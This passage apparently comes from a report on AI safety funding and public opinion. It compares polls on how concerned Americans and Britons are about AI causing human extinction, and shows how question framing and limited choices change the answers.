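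Warnings about extinction don't seem to have changed behaviour much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that these warnings have not produced sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. An earlier edition of the funding list, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), noted that nearly all the big donors had been giving for a long time, and that AI's growing fame had not yet brought in much money from new ones, apart from the OpenAI Foundation.

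### What people worry about when they have to choose

In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American adults how concerned they were about each of nine possible causes of human extinction. Of these adults, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI and 25% about an alien invasion. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov asked 1,128 American adults to choose up to three of the most likely causes from a list. Nuclear war came first, with 55% choosing it, while 16% chose AI and 2% chose an alien invasion, about the same share as chose a zombie apocalypse.

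AI's lead over aliens was therefore less than two to one when people could worry about everything, and eight to one when they had only three choices. The 2025 poll asked about likelihood instead of concern, but that probably doesn't explain the wider gap, because 44% of people in the 2023 poll thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe us out and 25% thought the same of aliens. Opinions may also have changed between the two polls. Still, having only three choices is more like having a budget, and people with that limit did not treat the two dangers as equal.

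Naming a danger can also create some of the worry about it. In the 2023 poll, 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than were concerned about extinction by AI, even though AI is just one possible cause. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) avoided this by asking people to name three likely causes without prompting. An estimated 9% of British adults would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and similar weapons, and 37% for pandemics.

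Even people who expect a catastrophe may not want politicians to concentrate on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken in May and June. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The title is a little unfair to these voters, because someone who thinks the danger is a long way off, or that politicians can't do anything about it, could give both answers.
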